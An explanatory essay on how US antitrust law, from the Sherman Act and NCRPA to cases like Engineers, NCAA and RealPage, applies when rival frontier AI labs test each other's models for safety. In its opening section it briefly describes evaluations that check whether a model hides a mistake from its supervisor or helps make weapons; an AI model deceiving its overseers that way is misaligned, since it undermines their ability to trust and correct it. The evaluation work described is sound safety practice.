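# Antitrust risk when frontier AI labs test each other's models for safety

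## What rival labs share in a safety test, and what Section 1 forbids

Frontier AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. They compete for the same customers and researchers. Each lab runs safety evaluations, which test whether a model might help someone make a weapon, deceive the people who supervise it, or otherwise act in ways its developer did not intend. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic ran such tests on each other's released models.

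In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts look hardest at agreements between competitors, such as rival AI labs. The section contains no exception for AI or for safety. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, thinks it possible, perhaps likely, that most joint safety work would survive a legal challenge, but he expects the uncertainty alone to keep some labs from trying it. His concession about present law carries some weight because he is arguing for new legal protections.

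### What changes hands

To evaluate a model, a tester gives it prepared tasks and scores what it does. The tester might ask a few hundred questions about handling dangerous pathogens and count how many the model answers usefully. Another test might involve giving the model a simulated office job, with files and an e-mail account, and checking whether it hides a mistake from its supervisor. Some tests need only an ordinary customer account, but others need things that a company would normally keep from a competitor. The table is ordered roughly from least to most revealing.

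| What one lab gives the other | Why the tester wants it | What a competitor could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary access to a released model through its API, the interface that customers' software uses | To send test questions and record the replies | Nothing that a paying customer could not |
| Results of tests on a released model | To compare faults and fix them | Weak points of a product already on sale |
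| A released model with its safeguards relaxed | Filters block dangerous requests and so hide what the model itself would do | The model's underlying abilities, and how much of its good conduct comes from the filters |
| Test sets | To run the same test at both labs | Which dangers the other lab worries about and how it measures them |
| An unreleased model | To find faults before the public meets them | The abilities of the next product, and perhaps a fair guess at its release date |
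| Internal methods and unpublished safety research | To repeat a test, improve it or adopt a safeguard | How the other lab builds and corrects its models |

The order is a judgement, and the details of an arrangement can change it. Test results are as sensitive as the model they describe. A rival can learn nearly as much from a report on a system that goes on sale in three months as from testing the system itself. Someone who sees only a pass or a fail learns much less than someone who can question the model for a week. The most important antitrust question is whether the material concerns a product that customers can already buy or one that the lab is still planning. Felstead notes in passing that access to a non-public model could let a competitor infer market-sensitive facts even if nobody hands over a launch calendar or a price list.

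Testing is one of seven forms of cooperation on his list. Labs could also share reports of safety incidents and near misses, exchange methods for making models behave as intended, pool computing power for safety work, jointly build models for use in testing, or agree on common technical standards. They can do some of this through an intermediary such as the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body for frontier AI safety, whose members have voluntarily agreed to share information. The seventh form is an agreement to pause development when a model crosses a danger threshold. The labs would then be agreeing to produce less, or later, and antitrust law treats such an agreement far more harshly than an exchange of test results.

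### Agreement and restraint

A plaintiff under Section 1 must prove that separate firms made an agreement, that the agreement restrained trade, and that the restraint was unreasonable.

The agreement need not be a signed contract. Felstead quotes the Department of Justice (DOJ), which counts any "understanding or meeting of the minds" between two or more competitors. If a lab tests its own model, dislikes the results and holds the model back for three months, Section 1 does not apply because the lab has not agreed with anyone, even though its customers may lose as much as they would from a cartel's delay. Section 1 still does not apply if a second lab sees the delay and chooses to wait as well, because courts have refused to treat firms that merely watch and match each other as parties to an agreement. Felstead cites *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007) for that point.

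OpenAI's charter shows how easily a company's own decision can become an agreement with a rival. The company commits to "stop competing with and start assisting" any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. On Felstead's reading, a promise only to stop competing could pass as OpenAI's own decision. But the other company would presumably have to accept any assistance, and the charter says the specifics will be worked out in "case-by-case agreements".

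Two labs that arrange to test each other's models have plainly made an agreement, so the legal question is what that agreement restrains. Often it restrains very little, because each lab still sets its own prices and release dates. But a side term can create a restraint, such as a promise to hold a model back until the other lab has finished testing it. The information the labs exchange can also create one. The attorneys general of 11 states and the District of Columbia told the federal agencies that an exchange of information can by itself support an antitrust violation, depending on the facts, according to the law firm Wiley's summary of their comment in *State Attorneys General Signal Enforcement Priorities for Competitor Collaborations* (2026).

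### Three ways to judge reasonableness

Since 1911 the U.S. Supreme Court has taken "restraint of trade" in Section 1 to mean undue restraint, a reading Justice Thomas restated in *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018). Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw a great deal of ordinary business. The FTC (the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with DOJ) gives the example of two people who form a partnership, which may be lawful even though they stop competing with each other. The Court has two main ways of deciding whether a restraint is undue.

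Under the per se rule, a court condemns an agreement because of its type, even if the defendants show that it did no harm or that they meant well. The rule covers a small group of restraints that "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output". These are typically agreements between competitors, and the standard cases are price fixing, bid rigging and market division. Felstead gives examples of how labs could break the rule inadvertently. Two labs might agree on a minimum price for their safest models so that both can afford the testing, or they might avoid duplicated effort by agreeing that one will serve businesses and the other consumers. An agreement to limit output ordinarily falls under the same rule, which is why a coordinated pause is much riskier than a joint test.

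Courts judge nearly all other agreements under the rule of reason, asking case by case whether the agreement harms competition and whether its benefits to competition justify the harm. The "quick look" is a shorter form of this inquiry that falls between the full rule of reason and the per se rule. Courts use it when, in the words of *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999), "an observer with even a rudimentary understanding of economics" could see that the arrangement would hurt customers. The plaintiff can then skip a detailed market study, and the defendants have to justify the arrangement at the outset.

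*American Express* shows the full inquiry at work. The company charged merchants higher fees than its rivals did, and its contracts forbade merchants to steer customers towards another card at the till. The United States and several states sued. Both sides accepted a framework in which the burden of proof moves back and forth:

1. The plaintiff must prove that the restraint has a substantial anticompetitive effect that harms consumers in the relevant market. Direct proof would be lower output, higher prices or worse quality. Indirect proof would be market power together with some evidence that the restraint harms competition.
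2. If the plaintiff succeeds, the defendant must show a procompetitive rationale for the restraint.
3. If the defendant succeeds in turn, the plaintiff must show that less anticompetitive means could reasonably achieve the same benefits.

The governments lost at step 1. They had evidence that merchants' fees rose, but the majority held that merchants and cardholders belonged to a single market, so cardholders' rewards counted too. The number of card transactions had also grown by 30% between 2008 and 2013. The Court found, by five votes to four, no proof that prices were above a competitive level or that the contracts had stifled competition.

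A lab should be careful about relying on this. American Express's restraints were vertical, meaning that they were in contracts with its customers, the merchants. An agreement between labs is horizontal because they compete with each other. In a footnote, the Supreme Court distinguished earlier cases about competitors, where it had found harm without precisely defining a market. One of those cases involved dentists who had agreed to withhold X-rays from insurers. A plaintiff with direct evidence against two labs might therefore have less to prove at step 1 than the governments did. Indirect proof might also be easier, because so few companies work at the frontier.

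If the plaintiff does show some harm from a joint evaluation, such as both labs postponing a product after reading each other's results, the labs would answer at step 2 that outside testers find faults their own staff miss, and that customers get a better product. That framing would help them, because courts have been wary of defendants who cite public safety as a reason to compete less. The amount of sharing begins to matter at step 3, where the plaintiff would ask whether the labs could have found the same faults with a released model, or through an independent evaluator that passed on only its conclusions. The labs can answer this easily if the test used only an API account. Answering becomes harder with each row of the table, and a lab that has opened its unpublished research to a rival needs to explain why sharing less would not have been enough.

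An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a legitimate joint project. Courts judge it together with the project, even if it would be unlawful on its own. For example, a testing lab might promise not to train its own models on the replies it collects. This restricts the lab, but few developers would open a model to a rival without it, and it applies only to replies from the test. A promise to match each other's release dates would be much harder to defend as part of an evaluation, since the tests can go ahead without it. In their comment, the state attorneys general argued for a strict version of the doctrine, under which a restraint must do more than accompany or facilitate a lawful project. It must be subordinate to the project, reasonably necessary to its purpose, and "essential or at least an important part" of the arrangement.

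### Who can sue, and for what

Four kinds of plaintiff can bring such a case, and they want different things from it.

DOJ can sue in civil court, and only it can bring criminal charges. The maximum penalties are a fine of $100 million for a corporation, and a fine of $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. The fine can rise to twice the conspirators' gain or twice the victims' loss where either figure exceeds $100 million. Every violation of the Sherman Act is technically a felony, but in a manual for federal prosecutors DOJ reserved criminal charges for "naked" or per se unlawful restraints among competitors, such as price fixing. An honest joint testing programme is far from that kind of conduct, though a secret understanding about launch dates would be much closer to it.

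The FTC brings cases under its own statute rather than the Sherman Act, but that statute's ban on "unfair methods of competition" covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and some other conduct. Cases usually end in an order to stop, either by consent or after a hearing before an administrative judge. In some circumstances, the FTC can go straight to federal court for an injunction.

State attorneys general can sue under federal antitrust law on behalf of their residents, or the state itself when it has bought the product. They can also enforce their own states' antitrust laws.

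Private plaintiffs bring most antitrust suits. A business or individual harmed by a violation can seek a court order against it and triple damages. A plaintiff who wins also recovers attorneys' fees. The FTC has said these remedies are meant to make costly litigation worthwhile for private parties. For two labs with very many paying users, a class action over a delayed or degraded product could cost more than the maximum criminal fine.

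These rights to sue are separate, so no plaintiff can waive another's. This limits what a lab can gain by asking the federal government first. Under the Department of Justice's *Antitrust Division business review procedure* (2010), a company can describe a plan and ask whether the Division intends to challenge it. A favourable reply covers only the firms that joined in the request. It states the Division's intention on the date of the letter, and the Division "remains completely free" to sue later. As of that 2010 text, the Division had never brought a criminal case after such a reply when the applicant had disclosed everything, so the letter gives considerable protection against prosecution. It is no defence against a customer's claim for triple damages, or against a suit by California or New York, which both signed the joint comment opposing special exceptions for particular industries.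 The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) adds that a letter rests on the facts the company presented. Labs that replace their models every few months could soon be running tests they never described to the Division.

An antitrust defendant can spend years in court even if it eventually wins. American Express was sued in October 2010, lost after a seven-week trial, won on appeal, and secured its final victory in June 2018. A lab's lawyers will weigh the risk of a similar suit against the benefit of a better test, and the balance depends on what the test requires. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) raises the possibility that fear of scrutiny is why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's released models in 2025. He expects more legal uncertainty once labs want access to each other's pre-release models and proprietary safety research. Where does the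 legal risk rise between using a customer's API account and seeing a rival's unpublished work, and why?

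## How courts treated safety reasons, output limits and information exchange

The nearest precedents for a joint AI safety test come from other industries. Carmakers, engineers, dentists and toolmakers have all had to defend cooperating with competitors, and several argued that they were protecting the public. Judges and enforcers have usually cared less about that motive than about what the competitors agreed to do and what they learned from each other.

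### Joint research that held a technology back

By the late 1960s exhaust fumes accounted for about 60% of US air pollution, and the federal government had encouraged carmakers to develop pollution-control devices together. Early in 1969 DOJ sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association under Section 1, arguing that they had used this cooperation to impede pollution control. The complaint accused the companies of eliminating competition at every stage from research to installation, and in buying patents from outsiders. Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported that the alleged delays went back to 1953.

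The case was settled without a trial after eight months of negotiation. A grand jury had already investigated the companies for eighteen months without indicting anyone. In *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1969), the federal court in Los Angeles approved the settlement as a consent decree, which a court can enforce. States and cities seeking triple damages wanted the companies to admit liability, but the companies refused to settle on those terms. The damages suits failed when the Ninth Circuit dismissed claims by 22 states and many other plaintiffs in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976). In an earlier ruling in the same litigation, the trial court noted that the plaintiffs had given up trying to prove a specific delay. The episode is good evidence of what DOJ was prepared to attack, but no trial established that the carmakers' joint work was illegal.

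The terms of the settlement are more useful to a lab's lawyers than the accusation. The 1969 decree stopped the carmakers from sharing confidential information about emission-control technology and from presenting a united front to regulators, according to a summary printed with Judge Curtis's order in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc* (1981). A ban on sharing confidential technology would rule out much joint safety research. The *Modified Final Judgment* (1982), from the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California, was narrower. It barred the companies from agreeing "to delay installation of Devices or otherwise restrain individual decisions as to installation dates", but allowed otherwise lawful joint research and development. It also required them to send DOJ a copy of certain agreements, including any that restricted publicity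 about their research.

An appendix to the 1982 judgment lists technical reports that the trade association had to give to the Environmental Protection Agency. The reports include laboratory cross-check charts and a proposal to circulate and cross-check cars from the 1970 model year. This looks much like a joint safety evaluation, where competitors measure the same product and compare their readings. The 1982 terms allowed such work as long as each company decided for itself when to install the resulting device.

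European regulators made a similar distinction half a century later. On 8 July 2021 the European Commission, which enforces the EU's ban on anticompetitive agreements, fined BMW and the Volkswagen group a total of €875,189,000. The two companies and Daimler had held regular technical meetings about a system that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust by injecting a fluid called AdBlue, according to EU Reporter's *Commission fines car manufacturers €875 million for restricting competition in emission cleaning*. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, said the companies had the technology to cut emissions further than the law required and had colluded to limit its use, according to DW's *EU fines German carmakers over alleged cartel activities* (2021). Autocar's *EU fines BMW, VW for colluding with Daimler on emissions tech* reported that the collusion ran from 2009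 to 2014. All the companies admitted taking part, but Daimler paid nothing because it had reported the cartel.

This was the first time the Commission had fined companies solely for restricting technical development, according to Slaughter and May's *Competition & Regulatory Newsletter* (2021). The carmakers had not fixed prices or divided up customers. The Commission reduced the fines by 20%, citing the novelty of the case, according to Kramer Levin's *Car Emissions Case*. It also told the carmakers that some of their joint work had raised no concern, including a standard filler neck for the AdBlue tank and a shared software platform for dosing the fluid.

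The decision does not bind American courts, but two AI labs could easily repeat the carmakers' mistake. They might agree on how to measure whether a model helps someone make a pathogen, which is comparable to the carmakers' agreement on the filler neck. If they also agreed that neither would make its model safer than a common passing score required, they would be doing roughly what BMW and Volkswagen were fined for, and customers who wanted a safer model could not get one from either lab.

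### Safety as a defence

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument most plainly in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred members from discussing fees with a client who had not yet chosen an engineer. The society argued that competitive bidding would lead engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act" (quoted in Felstead 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). It accepted that bad engineering can hurt people, but said that Congress had already chosen to rely on competition and that an exception for dangerous products would exempt a large part of the economy, including cars, drugs and aircraft parts.

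The dentists who withheld X-rays from insurers made a narrower argument in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers wanted the X-rays to check whether a treatment was necessary. The dentists replied that an insurer who judged a case from an X-ray alone might refuse to pay for care the patient needed. The Court saw this as the engineers' argument again, a claim that buyers would make dangerous choices if they got the information they wanted. It also found no evidence that the insurers' reviews had harmed patients. The case is relevant to the confidentiality terms of a joint test. An agreement between labs to hide poor results from customers, on the ground that customers might misread them, would be hard to defend. An agreement to leave out the instructions for making a pathogen would be much easier to defend, since customers can still learn that the model failed.

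In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), about a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., who defended poor people at public expense, refused new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court was willing to assume that the old fees were too low and that higher ones led to better representation, but it still condemned the boycott under the per se rule. The law firm Holland & Knight expects courts to be equally strict about AI. It warns that a safety justification is unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict production.

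*NCAA v. Alston* (2021) confirmed the rule but also helped collaborators in two ways. The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which runs US college sport, limited the education-related benefits that colleges could offer their athletes. It asked the Supreme Court for lenient treatment because amateur sport serves social as well as commercial ends. The justices unanimously refused and told the NCAA to take such requests to Congress. However, the NCAA had also argued that viewers value college sport partly because the players are amateurs. The trial court accepted this as a proper argument about competition, weighed the evidence for it, and upheld some of the NCAA's limits on pay, though not its limits on education-related benefits. The Supreme Court also said that a business does not have to use the least restrictive means of pursuing a legitimate aim. That should reassure a lab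 whose opponents argue that it could have run a test while sharing slightly less information.

Under these cases, labs cannot justify an agreement by arguing that competition itself makes AI unsafe, because the engineers lost with that argument. Labs can still argue that their cooperation gives customers a better product, but they will need evidence, such as a list of faults that the other lab found and they then fixed. The benefit must also come from the cooperation. If a lab agreed with a rival to delay a launch and spent the extra months fixing faults, its product would be better too, but a court would ask why it needed the rival's promise to do that work.

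Felstead suggests that frontier AI might cause catastrophes that fall largely on people who never bought anything from a lab, and he thinks a court could be more charitable to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. The possible scale of the harm is a better reason to treat AI differently than the harm to outsiders, because a collapsing bridge also kills people who never hired the engineer, and the Court knew that when it rejected the engineers' safety defense in 1978. But none of these four cases gives courts a way to measure that scale.

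### Limits on output

In an earlier NCAA case, *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), the Supreme Court explained why output limits usually fail and why some agreements that contain one still get a full hearing. The association had capped the number of college football games that could appear on television and had effectively fixed their price. The universities of Oklahoma and Georgia challenged the plan because they wanted to sell more games. The Court wrote that output limits between competitors are "ordinarily condemned as a matter of law under an 'illegal per se' approach".

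The Court nevertheless applied the rule of reason, because colleges cannot produce a football league without agreeing on common rules and a schedule. The NCAA still lost, because its plan meant fewer games on television at higher prices, and the colleges could have sold their games without it. The NCAA also said it was protecting stadium ticket sales. The Court rejected this as an attempt to shield one product from competition with another, and compared it to the engineers' argument.

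Two labs that test each other's models are also producing something that neither can make alone, so the case supports judging their main agreement under the rule of reason. It gives much less support to any limit on releases that they attach to the test. If the tester agrees to keep a serious fault secret for two weeks while the developer repairs it, the delay helps the test achieve its purpose, and the developer can keep selling its product. But if both labs also promise to release nothing new until the other has finished its repairs, they have limited output, and the promise is unlikely to qualify as an ancillary restraint. Holland & Knight similarly says that a court would see a collective promise to slow down very differently from a joint investment in safety research in which each company sets its own timetable.

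### Shared standards

A safety standard can help buyers and still exclude a competitor. Both effects were at issue in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988). Builders run electrical wires through tubes called conduit, which were traditionally made of steel. Indian Head made plastic conduit and wanted it approved in the National Electrical Code, a privately written safety code that many governments adopt as law. The steel producers said plastic conduit might give off toxic fumes in a fire. They also recruited about 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote at its annual meeting, where the proposal to approve plastic conduit failed by four votes.

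The steel producers argued that they had only been petitioning the government, since governments would adopt the code. The Court disagreed and let stand a jury's damages award, which was $3.8 million before tripling. It said private safety standards can benefit competition when experts decide on the merits and the procedure keeps members from using the vote to suppress a rival product. The fumes may have been a real danger, but a vote by 230 recruits could not establish whether they were.

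A product-safety standard survived an antitrust challenge in *SD3, LLC v. Black & Decker* (2015). SD3's business, SawStop, had invented a table saw whose blade stops almost at once when it touches skin. SD3 accused the big toolmakers of agreeing not to license the invention, allegedly because a company that adopted it would make the others look negligent in injury suits. It also claimed they had steered a private safety standard towards blade guards and away from its technology. The federal appeals court for the Fourth Circuit allowed the boycott claim to proceed but upheld the dismissal of the claims about the standard. The standard did not stop SawStop from selling its saws, and antitrust law did not oblige the toolmakers to support making its invention compulsory.

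Frontier labs could be accused on similar grounds. They can write a common test for a risk such as a model's willingness to help with cyberattacks, and leave each developer free to exceed it or use another test. The antitrust risk increases if a few labs draft a test that only they can afford, or quietly agree not to adopt an expensive safeguard so that none of them has to explain its absence.

### Exchanges of information

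A joint test always moves information between competitors, so the law on information exchange matters even to labs that never discuss prices or launch dates. In *United States v. Container Corporation of America* (1969), eighteen makers of cardboard boxes, which supplied about 90% of shipments from plants in the south-eastern United States, told each other on request the latest price they had charged or quoted to a particular customer. They had no agreement about what to charge, but the Supreme Court still found a violation because a few sellers dominated the market, their boxes were interchangeable, and customers bought on price. In that market, a seller that learned a rival's quote tended to match it when it might otherwise have charged less.

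*United States v. United States Gypsum Co.* (1978) kept that ruling from becoming a general ban. Plasterboard makers had telephoned one another to check the prices that customers said rivals had offered them. The industry was even more concentrated than the box makers' market, with eight companies making about 94% of national sales. The companies said they needed the calls to comply with a federal law on price discrimination. The Court refused to accept this as a blanket excuse, but it also said that exchanges between competitors can make a market work better and are not illegal in themselves. It said courts should consider the structure of the industry and the nature of the information, and that exchanges of current prices pose the greatest risk to competition. Because the case was criminal, the government also had to prove the defendants' intent.

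*Todd v. Exxon Corp.* (2001), a case about pay, sets out these factors most fully. An Exxon employee accused fourteen oil companies of exchanging detailed salary data about their professional and technical staff, partly through a consultant, to hold pay down. The companies allegedly employed 80% to 90% of the relevant workers. The federal appeals court for the Second Circuit revived her suit. It considered market concentration, whether the data were current or historical, how specific they were, and who could see them. The companies shared their figures with each other but kept them from employees, who could have used them to bargain. The court was also troubled that company representatives met to discuss the data.

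The first of these factors counts against two labs that test each other's released models, because so few companies build frontier models, but the rest are more favourable. Because the models are already on sale, the information is current but has little value as a forecast. Publishing the results gives customers the same information as the rival, which the oil companies did not do. The labs can also share less detail by reporting scores for whole categories of behaviour and leaving out how the model was built. AI models also differ from one another more than cardboard boxes do, so a lab that learns one fact about a competitor's model cannot immediately match it. Most of these advantages weaken when the model is unreleased.

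### Data pooled through a third party

Competitors can exchange information through a shared intermediary even if they don't talk to each other directly. Antitrust lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke arrangement, where the intermediary is the hub and its dealings with each competitor are the spokes. A plaintiff who alleges price fixing also has to prove a "rim", which is an agreement among the competitors themselves. The recent cases all concern pricing software, but the reasoning extends to an evaluator or industry body that works for several labs.

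RealPage sold software that recommended rents to landlords. It drew on confidential data from competing landlords, including new leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. DOJ sued the company in August 2024 and added six property managers the following January. RealPage agreed to a settlement in November 2025 without a trial, and the Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) contains no admission of wrongdoing. The Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025) explains the terms, which give unusually exact limits on what the software may use:

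- When the software recommends a rent, it generally cannot use non-public data from competing landlords.
- RealPage can train its models on non-public data only if the data are at least 12 months old and do not come from a lease still in force.
- Its existing models cannot estimate geographic effects for an area smaller than a state, and future models trained on sensitive non-public data cannot go below the national level.
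- RealPage cannot collect rivals' sensitive data through market surveys, or discuss pricing strategies or trends drawn from non-public data at its meetings with landlords.

The numbers would not transfer directly to AI. DOJ justified the age limit by the usual 12-month lease and said that the right limits depend on the facts of each industry. A frontier model can be out of date in well under a year. In May 2026, the government was still defending the settlement in court against a group that favours tougher enforcement (Perlman, 2026, *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

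Under terms the Justice Department (2026) filed in the same case that July, information does not become non-public or competitively sensitive merely because people have to buy it by subscription from a third party. By analogy, a lab could argue that a model's replies are public if anyone with a paid account can get them. The argument would not cover replies from a version with relaxed safeguards, which ordinary customers cannot buy.

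Two appeals courts have considered Rainmaker, a program from a company called Cendyn that recommends room rates to casino-hotels. In *Gibson v. Cendyn Group* (2025), the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal of a suit against hotels on the Las Vegas Strip. The plaintiffs had not alleged that Cendyn used one hotel's confidential data to advise another, and the hotels were free to ignore its recommendations. The ruling matters to OpenAI and Anthropic because the Ninth Circuit covers California, where both have their headquarters. But Paul, Weiss' *Third Circuit Revives Algorithmic Pricing Antitrust Claims Against Casino-Hotels* (2026) explains that the court never decided the plaintiffs' hub-and-spoke claim, because they had dropped it before the appeal.

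Hotel guests in Atlantic City did better on 29 July 2026, when the Third Circuit reversed the dismissal of their suit in *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc*. Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026) identifies the Third Circuit as the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss. The guests alleged that the hotels continuously gave Cendyn their current, non-public prices and occupancy, that the software processed the hotels' data together, and that each hotel knew the others were doing the same. The hotels accepted the software's recommended rate 90% of the time. Between 2017 and 2019 their occupancy fell by 8% while their room revenue rose by about 22%. This was unusual because casinos normally have good reason to fill cheap rooms with people who will gamble.

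The court repeated that exchanging information is not illegal in itself. It called an exchange "a facilitating practice that can help support an inference of a price-fixing agreement". The hotels pointed out that they could override the software, but the court gave this little weight compared with the 90% acceptance rate. It did not require the guests to explain in technical detail how the program combined the data, since plaintiffs can hardly explain proprietary software before they have seen it. The court assumed that the allegations were true, and the guests still have to prove them.

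Lawyers disagree about how much the two rulings conflict. Alston & Bird (2026) calls them a circuit split. Mayer Brown argues in *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) that both depend on whether the software pools competitors' non-public information, and that a claim survives if it does. Paul, Weiss explains the different results better, since the Las Vegas plaintiffs had not alleged pooling and were no longer pursuing the relevant claim. Mayer Brown's test is useful but too simple. The Third Circuit also relied on the acceptance rate, the concentrated market and the hotels' willingness to leave rooms empty, so pooling alone might not have been enough.

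According to the Atlantic City complaint, a Cendyn executive urged hotels to avoid a "race to the bottom", and the court read this as advice not to compete on price. People who work on AI safety use the phrase differently, to describe labs neglecting safety in order to ship first. But a plaintiff's lawyer who found it in an e-mail about a joint release schedule would quote it.

Routing a test through a third-party evaluator can therefore lower the risk, but only if the evaluator limits what it passes on. An evaluator that reports each lab's results to that lab alone, or publishes all results at once, gives no lab private information about its competitors. If it tells one lab how a rival's next model scored, it does part of what Rainmaker's software allegedly did. The resemblance is closer if the evaluator also recommends release dates and the labs nearly always follow them. Enforcers have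 said publicly that using an intermediary will not excuse collusion. Mayer Brown reports that in May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior official in DOJ's Antitrust Division, said that "software cannot launder collusion". Enforcers are unlikely to treat a human evaluator more leniently.

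## Legal protections built for collaborating rivals, 1984 to 2024

Competitors sometimes abandon a useful joint project because they fear a lawsuit they would probably win. Since 1984, Congress and the antitrust agencies (DOJ's Antitrust Division and the FTC) have tried to reduce that fear with legal protections. They did not design these protections for AI, but two labs planning a joint safety test can use the ones that remain.

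These protections vary widely in legal force. A statute binds courts, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, and an exemption is the strongest kind because it removes defined conduct from antitrust liability. Agency guidance only explains how the agencies intend to use their own powers. According to a legal note Mondaq published in autumn 2026, courts may still find this guidance persuasive in private and state cases.

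### The research statute

The oldest protection still in force is the *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* (NCRPA). The U.S. Congress passed the original version in 1984 to help companies do joint research. Felstead notes that its supporters argued the threat of litigation was holding back American technology. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Cooperative R&D*, the usual objection to joint ventures is that they weaken the competition that innovation depends on. Congress extended the statute to joint production in 1993 and to standards bodies in 2004.

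A "joint venture" under the Act does not have to be a new company. It can be "any group of activities" that two or more persons undertake for certain purposes, and performing a contract is enough. These purposes are the most relevant to a joint safety evaluation:

- "theoretical analysis, experimentation, or systematic study of phenomena or observable facts"
- developing or testing basic engineering techniques
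- applying scientific findings for experimental purposes, including the testing of "models, prototypes, equipment, materials, and processes"
- collecting, exchanging and analysing research or production information

Congress was thinking of physical models, but labs don't need to rely on the word "models". Running prepared tasks on a competitor's system is plainly experimentation, and comparing the scores is an exchange of research information. Felstead also thinks a well-drafted AI safety collaboration could qualify.

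A qualifying venture gets two protections automatically. First, courts must judge it under the rule of reason, even when the plaintiff sues under a state antitrust law. Second, the Act lets a defendant who substantially wins recover reasonable attorney's fees if the claim was "frivolous, unreasonable, without foundation, or in bad faith". A plaintiff who substantially wins still recovers reasonable fees.

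Guaranteeing that courts will apply the rule of reason may add little protection for a genuine joint test, since a court would probably have applied it anyway. The limit on damages is more valuable, but the labs have to file a notification to get it.

### How notification works

A party to the venture must notify both the Attorney General and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement, naming the parties and describing the nature and objectives of their work. Within 30 days of receiving the notification, one of the agencies publishes a notice in the *Federal Register* that identifies the parties and describes the planned activity in general terms. The agencies must keep the rest of the filing confidential, except in legal proceedings where a protective order covers it.

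The agencies do not approve the venture or rule on its legality. They show the parties the notice before publishing it, and a party that objects to the publicity can withdraw the notification but then loses the damages limit. Publicity would have done little harm to OpenAI and Anthropic, which announced their 2025 exercise themselves. It might matter more to labs that don't want customers to know about an unreleased model.

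The limit applies to claims filed after the notice appears, or after the 30-day deadline if the agencies miss it. A lab that waits until the ninetieth day to notify the agencies could therefore face a triple-damages claim during the first four months. Because the date of the claim matters more than the date of the harm, a notification can also protect earlier conduct that it describes.

The parties must report any change in membership within 90 days and can file further notifications to cover new activities. A notification suits frontier labs better than a letter about one fixed plan, because a notification about "testing language models for dangerous capabilities" would not obviously expire when a lab replaced its model. A notification that listed particular models would need updating more often.

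### A hypothetical claim

Suppose two labs test each other's models under a written agreement. Business customers sue and prove that the exchange of results unlawfully weakened competition and cost them $50 million. The example assumes that the harm began three years before judgment, that interest runs at 4% a year, and that the court sets the customers' legal fees at $10 million. It also assumes no interest without a notification, because a court can then add interest only in limited circumstances.

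| | Without notification | With an effective notification |
|---|---|---|
| Damages | $150 million | $50 million |
| Interest | None | About $6.2 million |
| Customers' legal fees | $10 million | $10 million |
| Total | $160 million | About $66.2 million |

Notification would save the labs nearly $94 million, although they would still owe a large sum for a safety project that earned them nothing. Congress applied the same limit to damages under state antitrust laws and to suits in which a state seeks money for its residents. A court could still order the labs to end the project, and DOJ and the FTC could still sue.

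The labs would lose the limit if the customers' losses came from conduct outside the notification, or if the labs had violated an earlier antitrust order against the same conduct.

### What the Act leaves out

Congress excluded several activities from the Act's definition of a joint venture, including some close to what labs might want to do. Competitors cannot use the Act to protect an exchange of information about costs, sales, profitability, prices, marketing or distribution unless the venture reasonably requires it. A similar exclusion covers information about production. A launch date is probably marketing information. Two labs could argue they need to exchange dates to finish a test before a launch, but they would have trouble explaining why either needs the other's schedule for the rest of the year.

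The exclusion for output limits is stricter because it makes no allowance for restrictions that the project reasonably requires. The Act does not protect agreements "restricting, requiring, or otherwise involving" a party's own production, marketing, distribution or provision of a product, apart from narrow exceptions such as licensing what the venture invents. If one lab promised not to release a model until the other had finished testing it, a court might accept the promise as an ancillary restraint under ordinary antitrust law, but the NCRPA would not cover the promise or any damages it caused. In the hypothetical case, customers who proved such an agreement would again claim $150 million. A coordinated pause is even further from qualifying for protection.

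The Act is more permissive about terms that protect secrets. The parties can restrict each other's outside research when this is reasonably necessary to prevent misuse of proprietary information. A promise not to train a model on replies collected during a test would have a good chance of qualifying.

The 2004 amendments mainly protect the organisation that writes a standard, which limits their use to labs that want a common safety standard. To qualify, the organisation must plan or develop voluntary standards through an open process with a balance of interests, due process, consensus and a right of appeal. A group of leading labs would have difficulty meeting those conditions. Even if it met them, Congress specifically excluded participating companies from the definition of a standards organisation. A company that takes part in unlawful standard-setting and stands to benefit directly can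 still owe triple damages. Labs designing a test together would do better to file a notification for their own research venture.

### Safety zones, until the agencies withdrew them

The agencies also used to publish "safety zones", conditions under which they would not challenge an arrangement except in extraordinary circumstances. The Justice Department says these zones are weaker than legal safe harbours because the agencies can still challenge conduct inside them.

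One zone, which the agencies introduced in 1993 and revised in 1996, covered surveys of prices and pay in health care. A third party had to run the survey, and any data it gave to competitors had to be more than three months old. Each published statistic had to draw on at least five providers, with none supplying more than 25% of the data, and nobody could be allowed to identify a provider's figures from it. Many companies outside health care borrowed these rules. The rules would have helped frontier labs less, because the zone concerned prices and wages rather than research, and because a statistic drawn from five labs may reveal a good deal about each of them.
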